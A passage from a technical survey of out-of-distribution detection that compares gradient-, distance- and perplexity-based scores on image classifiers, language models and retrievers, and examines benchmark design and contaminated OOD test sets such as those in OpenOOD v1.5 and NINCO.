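| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| GROOD | 91.2 / 93.8 | 78.9 / 84.4 | 83.4 / 92.2 | 78.9 / 94.8 |

GROOD improved most on ImageNet-1K and did slightly worse than the softmax score on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. It also worked on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with AUROCs of 76.5% and 90.8%. GradNorm scored below chance on that network, at 39.3% and 41.8%.

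An ablation on CIFAR-10 measures how much the gradient's direction contributes. A score based only on the gradient's L1 norm reached 89.4% on near-OOD inputs and 92.4% on far-OOD inputs, and the full method scored 1.8 and 1.4 points higher. The position of the OOD prototype can matter more. When ElAraby and colleagues built the prototype from 100 images of the actual OOD test set, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.9% to 91.0%. An operator wouldn't normally have such images, but the result suggests that a better artificial prototype could help considerably.

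GROOD needs no backward pass, because its formula uses only the feature vector and the stored prototypes. It must, however, store a gradient for each training image. For ImageNet's 1.3 million images and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, these gradients take up roughly 10 gigabytes before compression.

### Removing the most influential features

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (ICCV 2025) uses a gradient to decide which features to remove. It differentiates the predicted class's logit with respect to the feature vector z, sets the 5% of features with the largest derivatives to zero, and computes the energy score from the new logits. A low score means the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The rationale is that unfamiliar images often get a high logit from a few accidental activations, while the logit of a familiar image depends more evenly on its features.

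Suppose the predicted class has weights (2, 1, 1). Two images with features (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3) both get a logit of 8. Removing the first feature, which has the largest weight, leaves logits of 2 and 6, so the first image, which depended more on that feature, now looks less familiar.

To avoid running the later layers again, the method estimates the new logits to first order:

f′ ≈ f + J · (z′ − z)

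where z′ is the altered feature vector and J contains the derivatives of all the logits with respect to the features. On a DenseNet, this took 1.98 times as long as the softmax score and 1.75 times the memory. Running the later layers again took 3.78 times as long.

If the features feed straight into the final linear layer, however, the derivative of a class's logit is that class's weight vector. This vector is the same for every image with the same predicted class, so the method could choose which features to remove for each class in advance. The first-order estimate is also exact, because the layer is linear. The reported settings for convolutional networks use these features, so any benefit there can't come from gradients that vary more among unfamiliar images with the same predicted class.

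With a DenseNet, the method's average FPR95 was 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.9% and 28.3% for ConjNorm, the best competing method in the paper. But in the ablation, the figure for what appears to be the same CIFAR-100 setting is 25.8%, the same as the main table's figure for a combination with ASH.

The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports identical results for six rival methods on a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, which is implausible for such different networks. The results for five of these six also match the MobileNet results in Behpour and colleagues' paper. In that paper's ResNet-50 table, ReAct has an FPR95 of 24.2% on SUN and 33.9% on Places, whereas *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports 33.3% and 43.7% for its own method. Its claimed lead over ReAct on those two datasets therefore probably comes from using the wrong network's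 figures.

### Whether gradients contain more than features

GradOrth and GROOD can't separate two images with identical feature vectors, because the feature vector determines both scores. The same is true of *Gradient Short-Circuit* when it uses the features that feed the final linear layer. These methods may still make better use of the features than a simpler score does.

Gradients of earlier layers can contain more information. Suppose a hidden layer turns activations h into features z = ReLU(Wh). Each entry of the gradient with respect to W is an entry of h times a number that reflects how strongly the corresponding unit affects the output. Two images can have the same z but different h, and their gradients then usually differ. But h is available from the forward pass, so a detector could use it directly, as the Mahalanobis detector does when it combines several layers. Any advantage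 of using the gradient would come from how it weights those activations.

Wu and colleagues compared features and gradients using the same kind of detector, based on nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, switching from features to gradients cut the average FPR95 from 56.3% to 43.4% on the ResNet-50 and from 60.4% to 56.3% on the vision transformer. The average fell by about 20 points on the other two networks, but the features performed so badly there (AUROCs near 50%) that almost any change might have helped.

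GradOrth's results suggest the opposite. Averaging its projections over all layers raised the FPR95 on the ResNet-50 from 18.9% to 20.4%. A simple average may be a poor way to combine layers, so the earlier gradients may still contain useful information. Wu and colleagues' comparison gives gradients another advantage, because it uses gradients from every layer but features from a single late one. A fairer test would give the detector the activations of all layers, rescaled and reduced in the same way as the gradients. Nobody has run this test, so the earlier layers' activations might provide the same gain without a backward pass.

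## Distance and gradient detectors on language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large share of the web before adapting it to a task, so few ordinary sentences are unlike everything in its pretraining data. Researchers therefore tend to define OOD by the task. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines an input as OOD if it differs from the reference data for a particular deployment, whatever the pretraining data contained. For a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news, a chat transcript is OOD even if the pretraining data included millions of chats.

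A language model's output also differs from a classifier's. The model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new softmax over its vocabulary for each one, so the answer as a whole has no top-class probability. Each token has its own feature vector, and a detector has to combine these vectors, usually by averaging them.

Studies of language models also often try to detect something other than inputs unlike the training data. Some treat toxic prompts as the OOD class, and others use OOD scores to find wrong answers. But a toxic prompt can closely resemble the training data, and a model can give wrong answers about subjects that the data covers well.

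### Distances between prompts

Image detectors can be applied almost unchanged to models that sort texts into fixed classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance to a guardrail, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages each prompt's token vectors from the second-to-last layer and flags prompts whose average vector is far from the means of both classes. The distance is meant to detect whether a prompt is of a new kind, not whether it is harmful.

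SNGP also works with text classifiers. The 2020 SNGP paper added the Gaussian-process output layer to BERT, an early transformer, and tested the resulting model on CLINC150, which contains requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories and requests that fit none of them.

Saghir tested distances on newer models and found two ways they can mislead. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Saghir used nine numbers to summarise how the model's activations changed from layer to layer as it read a text, then scored the text by the Mahalanobis-style distance between its numbers and those of 200 to 250 normal texts. The OOD texts were toxic conversations, hate speech, spam and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, so the labels describe harmful or unwanted content more than unfamiliar content.

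The first problem is that differences in message length can inflate detection results. One rival score, adapted from a method for generated text, separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 91.9%. This fell to 53.0% when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, so much of the apparent detection had come from the difference in length. Another rival fell only from 89.0% to 82.8%. Matching by length discards messages at lengths that only one group uses, so the lower figures don't describe the whole dataset.

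The second problem is that a distance can rank the groups backwards even when the features distinguish them. On hate speech, with lengths matched, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% using the nine features, while the distance score reached 44.4% on the same texts. The explanation is in the average squared distance of a group from the reference, which is the sum of two parts:

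(distance of the group's centre from the reference)² + (spread of the group around its own centre)

Suppose normal texts have a centre term of 0 and a spread of 9, and hateful texts have a centre term of 2 and a spread of 5. The hateful texts are centred farther away, but their average squared distance is only 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 9 for the normal texts. Saghir found this pattern for hate speech and toxic conversations. Expanding the hateful group around its centre until the spreads were equal raised AUROC from 44.4% to 54.5%. On spam, where the OOD group's wide spread had been helping detection, equalizing the spreads lowered AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%.

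These reversals are modest, with most of the backward scores between 43% and 47%. In practice, the distance was useless on those tasks, and reversing its sign would not make a good detector. The reversals also did not occur in every evaluation. In ten earlier evaluations, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. However, the direction of the main results held across model families, with 19 of 20 comparisons on five models falling on the expected side of chance.

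### Perplexity and embedding distances

For generated text, the closest relative of the softmax score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own output. Its logarithm is

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the input, yₜ is the token at position t, and T is the length of the output. If a model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. Higher perplexity should mean a less familiar input.

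Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that this expectation can fail badly. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity was lower on these than on BBC articles. A common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this is easy to predict once it has begun, which may partly explain why perplexity stays low on useless summaries.

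Ren and colleagues instead measure distances between embeddings, which are averages of the final-layer token vectors. The input embedding comes from the encoder, which processes the text, and the output embedding comes from the decoder, which generates the answer. Because there are no classes, they fit one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs, then compute the Mahalanobis distance to each.

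They also adapted relative Mahalanobis distance. In image classifiers, the background Gaussian is fitted to the training set. Here it is fitted to outside text, using C4, a large collection of web pages, for summarisation and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, for translation. For the output distance, they run the model on the background inputs and use the embeddings of its outputs. A third score comes from a logistic regression trained to tell task embeddings from background embeddings. Relative Mahalanobis distance and the logistic regression therefore both use auxiliary data, as Outlier Exposure does, but they leave the language model unchanged.

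The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first three columns are for the summariser, and the last four are for a translation model trained on English–French text from the WMT15 collection.

| Score | CNN, Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Chat dialogues | Law | Medical | IT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 85.1 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| Distance, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 99.5 | 51.1 | 70.4 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
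| Relative distance, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 38.9 | 84.0 | 95.9 | 96.9 |
| Logistic regression, input | 99.7 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Distance, output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| Relative distance, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 35.5 | 84.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 |

Distances were far better than perplexity on almost every test. For the other news sources, output embeddings gave better distances than input embeddings. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries.

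None of the scores detected the legal text. It shared 48.8% of its distinct words with the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model also translated it well, so accepting it was arguably right, even though the benchmark counts this as a failure.

### Deciding when to generate

A summariser can work well on articles from a new publisher, so rejecting all OOD inputs would discard good summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output, so that the model could withhold only the bad ones. Human raters scored summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well the predictions agreed with these scores. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

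On BBC articles, perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and the relative output distance only 0.053. On chat dialogues, perplexity's τ dropped to 0.068. On a mixture of all the datasets, perplexity reached 0.300 and the distance 0.385. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores gave a τ of 0.415 on the mixture and 0.250 on BBC articles alone. Perplexity thus helps to rank familiar inputs, and the distance identifies inputs on which the model is likely to do badly, much as DDU uses entropy for the first task and density for the second. In translation, the same combination raised τ from 0.286 to as much as 0.361.

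Relative distance has an advantage over logistic regression for this purpose because it placed articles from other publishers between BBC articles and dialogues, while the regression gave nearby and distant sources similar scores. With the combined score, the model abstained first on Reddit stories and dialogues, and it kept the CNN and BBC articles until it had withheld about 30% of all summaries.

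### What averaging hides

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use the same tasks and argue against averaging the token vectors. Suppose every familiar text has two token vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can tell them apart.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it, using a softmax over their dot products with w. With w = (1, 1), the familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 and get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). The unfamiliar tokens both have dot products of 0, so they get equal weights and their average stays at (0, 0). AP-OOD pools the training texts in the same way and measures how far a text's average is from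 the training average along w. It uses many such directions. With enough of them and equal token weights, it reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

With the summariser's input embeddings and no outlier text, AP-OOD averaged an FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues' logistic regression had already reached 99.7% on these articles, but it needed background text. AP-OOD can also use such text, and its results improve with more of it.

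The gain was much smaller in translation. FPR95 averaged 70.4% with AP-OOD and 77.1% with perplexity, so AP-OOD still accepted most of the OOD sentences.

Perplexity did surprisingly well in these tests, with a better average FPR95 than every output-embedding method except AP-OOD. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a source sentence allows few correct translations, whereas an article allows many good summaries, so high perplexity is a clearer warning in translation. That doesn't explain why Ren and colleagues got much worse results for perplexity in translation. On IT text, its AUROC was 34.3% in their study and 91.3% in Hofmann and colleagues' study, and on subtitles it was 35.9% and 91.3%. Both groups trained a base-size transformer on the same English–French collection, but they used different optimisers and numbers of training steps, and may have generated the translations differently.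 Perplexity's performance seems to depend on such details enough that one result can't settle whether it works.

### Gradients of a retrieval model

A language model has many more losses to differentiate than a classifier does. In *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to determine, before anyone had searched a new collection of documents, whether a retriever could handle it. A retriever turns documents and search queries into vectors and matches them by similarity.

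Their score, GradNormIR, treats each document as if it were a query. It randomly masks parts of the document's representation, and uses the most similar other documents as correct matches and documents close to those matches as wrong ones. The contrastive loss is low when the masked document is much more similar to the correct match than to the wrong ones. GradNormIR computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the retriever's parameters and averages its L2 norm over the matches. A large average indicates that the document is OOD, as in Lee and AlRegib's detector but unlike in GradNorm, where a small norm indicates OOD.

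Ko and colleagues count a document as OOD if the retriever fails to find it among its top results for a relevant query, so in effect they are predicting retrieval errors. On ten datasets from BEIR, a retrieval benchmark, the BGE model's average retrieval score was about 73 for all documents, 65 for those that GradNormIR flagged, and 70 for those that the best competing method flagged. Most of the difference came from a few datasets. On DBPedia the score fell from 59.7 to 31.5, but on three others flagged documents were about as easy to find as the rest, with scores of 99 or more.

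### Gradients and wrong answers

Recent gradient scores for chat models mostly aim to predict wrong answers. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) compute the gradient g, with respect to the model's parameters, of the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Their score is the squared length of g.

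The derivation treats the model's parameters as uncertain. If they vary slightly with covariance C, the variance of the predicted probability is approximately gᵀCg, where g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters. Estimating C for a large model requires training data that outsiders rarely have, so Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves ‖g‖². This ignores how precisely the training data determine each weight. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3) both get a score of 9, but if the first weight has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 1, the correct values are 0.9 and 9. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that using a covariance estimated from the wrong data can be more harmful than ignoring the covariance.

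They tested four language models on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The second row adds p(1 − p), averaged over the tokens, as a measure of ambiguity. In the third, the model judges its own answer. AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones, in per cent:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 52 | 55 |
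| Gradient norm and ambiguity combined | 61 | 63 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 69 | 55 |

The gradient alone performed close to chance on factual questions. One likely reason is that the derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A confidently wrong answer therefore tends to have a small gradient and look certain. The method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives tested, but its results varied so much between models that Grünefeld and colleagues advise against relying on it for individual answers.

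They deliberately didn't test OOD detection because, in their view, a correct measure of parameter uncertainty may fail an OOD benchmark. A linear classifier can have low uncertainty about a point far from its training data if the point is also far from the decision boundary.

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the gradient's direction. For each question, it computes the loss on a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", whatever the model would actually answer. It takes the gradient of this loss with respect to each layer's down-projection, the weight matrix that maps the wide activations inside a feed-forward block back to the model's main vector. It measures the cosine similarity between each layer's gradient and average gradients from questions that the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small transformer turns these similarities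 into a prediction.

On four question sets and eleven models, the detector distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with 71% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It predicted with at least 94% accuracy whether a model would decline to answer. Kamat and colleagues report that it beat confidence-based methods by 3 to 8 points at finding wrong answers. But the detector is trained on labelled examples of the model's own successes and failures, which an ordinary OOD detector doesn't have. Beating confidence scores also doesn't show that gradients work better than activations, which is still an open question for images too.

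*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies two OOD scores for classifiers to generated answers, using features without gradients. Features from false answers were less closely aligned with the output layer's weight vectors and lay nearer to its decision boundaries than features from correct answers.

### The models tested

The best evidence for detecting unfamiliar text comes from small or old models. Ren and colleagues used only encoder–decoder models that predate current chat models. Hofmann and colleagues used the same types of model and added Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters. Saghir's largest model has 4 billion parameters. Grad Detect tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Grünefeld and colleagues tested models with up to roughly 10 billion, but both studies measured whether answers were correct.

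Applying these detectors to the largest models poses problems besides the computing power required. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these models' training data are often secret and so broad that suitable OOD test sets are hard to find. Training in several phases also makes it unclear which distribution should count as familiar. Methods that use parameter gradients also need access to the model's weights, which an operator lacks if they can reach the model only through a company's interface.

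## How the designs compare on common tests

Methods can't be ranked by comparing figures from separate papers. Liu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 47.6% for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, while Sharifi and colleagues measured 64.4% for the same method and dataset. The two groups used different networks and auxiliary outliers. The 17-point gap between their results is larger than many of the leads papers report for one method over another.

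*OpenOOD v1.5*, which covers about 40 methods, compared the test settings of more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern in which OOD datasets were paired with which training data. Some papers, including ODIN's, had tuned on the same OOD data they used for testing. Others used resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, which are easy to detect because they contain obvious processing artefacts. ODIN's FPR95 of 3.8%, for example, was measured on resized LSUN. The benchmark leaves out both resized datasets.

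### Datasets and rules in OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four standard tests:

| Training data | Near-OOD inputs | Far-OOD inputs | Auxiliary outliers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
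| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

CIFAR's near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR itself does, and its far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied for a split by content, so the developers grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors handled them. This grouping is part of the reason detectors score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD sets.

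No class may appear in both the auxiliary outliers and the OOD test sets. The first version of OpenOOD allowed such overlap, which let a network learn to recognise the test classes directly. ImageNet-1K has no auxiliary outliers because the developers found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test sets.

Methods with adjustable settings are tuned on separate validation images. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that the test leaves out. This is much stricter than tuning on the test classes, but TinyImageNet is also the source of one of the near-OOD test sets.

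The OpenOOD website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), hosts leaderboards for these four tests and for two "full-spectrum" tests, which add altered images of the training classes. Researchers still use the protocol, and ElAraby and colleagues followed it for GROOD, published in 2025.

### Rankings on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 figures are averages over three ResNet-18 training runs, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from one ResNet-50.

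| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 / 73.9 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 54.3 / 69.3 | 49.7 / 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
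| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
| Confidence branch | 89.8 / 92.9 | 71.6 / 68.9 | 79.1 / 90.4 | 70.7 / 83.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not run |

The benchmark doesn't include Lee and colleagues' confidence loss with generated samples. The most similar method in the table is Outlier Exposure. DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch is a second output that learns to estimate the network's confidence.

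No method leads on every dataset. ASH was the best post hoc method on ImageNet-1K, at 78.2% on near-OOD tests and 95.7% on far-OOD tests. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3% and 78.5%, both more than 12 points below the softmax score. ODIN did worse than the softmax score on every near-OOD test but better on three of the four far-OOD tests. The Mahalanobis detector did worst when it combined several layers. In the original paper, Lee and colleagues got their best results by combining layers, but they tuned the detector on OOD images.

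Outlier Exposure had the highest near-OOD score in the table on all three datasets where it was tested. The developers say that auxiliary outliers help mainly when they resemble the test inputs and don't seem to help with far-OOD inputs. Their figures only partly support the second claim. Outlier Exposure beat the softmax score by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets and 3.7 on CIFAR-100's, but was 1.1 points lower on ImageNet-200's. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, achieved a high far-OOD score without outliers (96.7% on CIFAR-10).

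Methods that change training did best on CIFAR, while post hoc scores did best on ImageNet-1K. The benchmark's developers suggest that the more complex training methods may need larger networks or longer training. For ImageNet-1K, they used published networks where they could and otherwise fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs, so some of these methods affected the features only during fine-tuning.

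### GradNorm on CIFAR and on ImageNet

In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 77.0% for the softmax score. In the benchmark's ImageNet-1K tests, GradNorm also did better than the softmax score on far-OOD inputs, with an AUROC 5 points higher, and ranked sixth among 19 post hoc methods. Two of the benchmark's three far-OOD sets, iNaturalist and Textures, come from the same sources as sets Huang and colleagues used.

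The advantage doesn't extend to near-OOD inputs, where GradNorm was 3 points behind the softmax score and ranked thirteenth. On CIFAR-10 it was close to chance and second to last among 20 methods. The CIFAR-100 result conflicts with the original paper, in which Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20 and GradNorm's average FPR95 was 14.5 points better than the energy score's. With the benchmark's ResNet-18, GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC was 10.6 points worse than energy's. The measures and OOD sets differ, but a reversal this large suggests that GradNorm's performance depends heavily on the network, as Lee, Lehman and colleagues had also found.

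### Whether to flag a blurred dog

The full-spectrum tests add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes to the in-distribution test set. The detector should accept these while still rejecting images of other things. On ImageNet-1K, adding these images lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, losing most of its advantage over chance. GradNorm did better than the softmax score on these tests, with 62.7% on near-OOD inputs and 83.5% against 72.3% on far-OOD inputs.

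The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector flags a blurred dog as unknown, on the grounds that people wouldn't call it unknown. But the classifier labels only 54.4% of this expanded test set correctly, compared with 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images. An operator who wants to avoid wrong labels might therefore want the detector to flag many such images.

Mucsányi and colleagues made the opposite choice in their uncertainty benchmark, where corrupted ImageNet images are the OOD inputs. Responding to blur would therefore improve a detector's score on their benchmark but lower it on the other.

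### One score for several tasks

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether one uncertainty score can serve several purposes. Their 13 tasks include these:

- Predicting how much human annotators disagree about an image. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the annotators' disagreement. The Mahalanobis detector, which was best at detecting corrupted images, had almost no correlation.
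- Separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Most methods came within 1.4 points of an ordinary classifier's AUROC. Evidential networks did better, but their classifiers were less accurate.
- Withholding the least certain predictions to make the rest more accurate. Nearly every method did about equally well, and the Mahalanobis detector did clearly worse. The evidential networks lost their advantage because this measure also depends on accuracy.
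- Giving probabilities that match how often the predictions are right. Temperature scaling improved this greatly, although it was no better than an ordinary classifier at separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that no single score works for everything. Some methods use a formula to split their uncertainty into ambiguity and unfamiliarity, but in practice the two parts were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet for every method tested. They estimate that a correlation of up to 0.45 is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set. Using the Mahalanobis distance for unfamiliarity and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty for ambiguity gave a correlation of only 0.15. DDU divides the two tasks in the same way.

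DUQ took part only in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, whose rankings are a poor guide to performance on ImageNet.

### OOD test sets that contain training classes

A benchmark penalises a detector for accepting any image in an OOD set, even if the image shows an object the classifier knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. Many contained objects from ImageNet's own classes:

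| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of the overlap comes from similar class names, such as hayfield in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, a picture happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

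This overlap can make a better classifier score worse as a detector. In one OOD image, a flying fox hangs near some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 was scored as correct for rejecting the image, after predicting "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

The effect on scores is large. Suppose a detector rejects every true OOD image in Places but accepts 95% of the images of ImageNet classes, as it does with other familiar images. Its FPR95 is then 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%. Some published results are far lower. Seleznova and colleagues measured 38.6% for DICE on Places, and Wu and colleagues reported 0.0% for one of their detectors. Assuming that both groups used the usual selection from Places, these detectors must have rejected many images of objects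 that their classifiers were trained to recognise. The objects may be small or partly hidden, but it's hard to count all of these rejections as successes.

The same reasoning implies a limit on AUROC for SSB-hard, which OpenOOD v1.5 uses as a near-OOD set. If a detector separates the true OOD images perfectly but can't distinguish the other 41.6% from the in-distribution test images, its AUROC is 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 79%. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet may therefore partly reflect images mislabelled as OOD.

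The overlapping images also made Mahalanobis distance's advantage over the softmax score look smaller than it is. Removing them from Species lowered FPR95 by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6 points for the softmax score. On Places, the reductions were 26.3 and 19.6 points.

Another problem with ImageNet-O is that it is biased against the softmax score, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. This probably explains the softmax AUROC of 28.2% that Kotelevskii and colleagues measured on it.

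### The NINCO test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. ImageNet-OOD, also hand-curated, has 31,807 images from 637 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a test of semantic shift.

Even the best detector on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals are hard for people too, but a transformer trained on the classes of ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of them as fur seals, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

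NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, which a failed camera might produce. Mahalanobis distance rejected all the black, white and grey images on the vision transformer but accepted all of them on a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each failed more than one of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. The relative version was still among the most reliable methods on photographs, so a detector with a good average on photographs may still miss a camera failure.

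### Architecture, pretraining and augmentation

More accurate networks don't necessarily detect OOD inputs better. In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, two transformers classified over 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but had no clear advantage at detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best post hoc scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Researchers developed most post hoc scores on convolutional networks, and their settings may not suit other designs.

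Changing the network can reverse how a score ranks inputs. Seleznova and colleagues found that ReAct's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 81.3% with one publicly available network and 21.0% with another, which is far below chance.

The type of pretraining also affects detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected NINCO images better than other networks of similar accuracy, especially with scores that use the feature vector. Networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, were among the most accurate classifiers but did surprisingly poorly at detection. The benefit of pretraining was less consistent in Seleznova and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where the softmax score's AUROC was lower on the pretrained network (61.7%) than on the other (71.5%). Contaminated test sets can't fully explain this, because the softmax score's AUROC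 also fell on iNaturalist, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found little contamination.

Training a network on altered copies of its images, called data augmentation, can improve detection more than changing the score. On ImageNet-1K, switching from the softmax score to ASH raised near-OOD AUROC by 2.2 points. Training with AugMix, which blends each image with distorted versions of itself, raised ASH's AUROC by another 4.0 points, to 82.2%, and made the classifier slightly more accurate.

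### The designs side by side

Each pair of numbers in the last column of this table gives the near-OOD and then the far-OOD AUROC, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Most pairs come from OpenOOD v1.5. ElAraby and colleagues measured GROOD under the same protocol, and Hofman and colleagues measured DUQ in a similar but separate test. The other results used different settings, so they can't be ranked against the pairs. Accuracy changes are in percentage points on CIFAR-10.

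| Design | Added in training | Extra data | Cost in training / at test time | Effect on accuracy | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Nothing | None | None / none | None | 88.0 / 90.7 |
| Confidence loss with GAN | Low confidence on generated images | OOD images for tuning | Two more networks / none | Not noticeable | FPR95 60.9%, CIFAR-10 against LSUN, VGGNet |
| Outlier Exposure | Low confidence on real outliers | Outliers | Outliers in every step / none | −0.4 | 94.8 / 96.0 |
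| Energy fine-tuning | Margins for the energy score | Outliers | Fine-tuning with outliers / none | +0.3 to −6.6 | FPR95 3.3%, CIFAR-10, six OOD sets |
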